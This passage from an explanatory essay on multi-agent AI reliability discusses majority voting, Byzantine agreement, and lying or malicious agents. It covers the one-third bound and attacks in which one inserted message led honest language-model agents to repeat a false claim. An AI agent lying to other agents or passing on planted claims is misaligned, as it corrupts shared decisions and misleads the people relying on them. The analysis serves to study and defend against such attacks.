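The puzzle suited this method unusually well because a short computer program can solve it and every agent received a correct strategy in its instructions. If the strategy had been wrong, all the voters would have followed it. Meyerson and colleagues say that planning is harder to vote on than carrying out a plan, and they report only preliminary experiments in which agents also divide up the task. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's success to small steps combined with cross-checking. Its theory covers failures that leave something missing,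 and it excludes ordinary debate between agents because a message in a debate can be persuasive, confident and wrong.

### Agreement when some agents lie

MAKER's calculation assumes that agents make only honest mistakes, but a Byzantine agent may lie and tell different agents different things. In *Byzantine agreement*, the honest members of a group must all settle on the same value despite the Byzantine ones, and if the honest members all start with the same value, they must keep it. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that, without signed messages, this is possible only if fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine.

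Three agents that exchange unsigned messages cannot reliably agree if one of them lies. Suppose agent A has to tell B and C whether to release a software update, and it tells B to release it and C to wait. When B and C compare notes, C reports the opposite order from the one B received. B would get the same report if A were honest and C were lying, so B cannot tell which of them is lying. With a fourth agent, the three that receive the order can exchange reports and follow the majority. If one of them lies, the other two outvote it. If A lies, the three honest agents all see the same reports and reach the same decision. In general, agreement through unsigned messages requires that fewer than a third of the agents lie. Signed messages remove this limit because C can then prove what A told it.

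The theorem treats the number of liars as fixed and assumes that honest members follow the rules, but an honest language model can start repeating a lie after reading it. Five agents should be able to tolerate one liar, but not two. If each of the four honest agents has a 37% chance of adopting the liar's claim in a single round (β = 0.37), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, and the team is then past its limit. That value of β comes from agents repeating a codeword, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the calculation still suggests that agents should commit to their votes before they read each other's arguments, as MAKER's voters in effect do.

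Xie and colleagues' attacks are only partial evidence about Byzantine agents. Their attacker inserted one message and had no further control, so the high success rates came from honest agents passing the claim on. An agent that lies repeatedly, adjusts to objections and tells each of the other agents something different would be a harder test.

MAKER's formula gives a rough idea of how many extra calls it would take to resist malicious voters. Suppose a random 10% of the calls on every move are malicious and all choose the same wrong answer, while the rest are right 99% of the time. The right answer then receives 89.1% of the votes on average. A 99% chance of a flawless run would require a lead of nine votes instead of four, which takes between 11 and 12 calls per move instead of about four. An attacker who could concentrate malicious calls on one move would need far fewer of them, because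 a single wrong move spoils the run.
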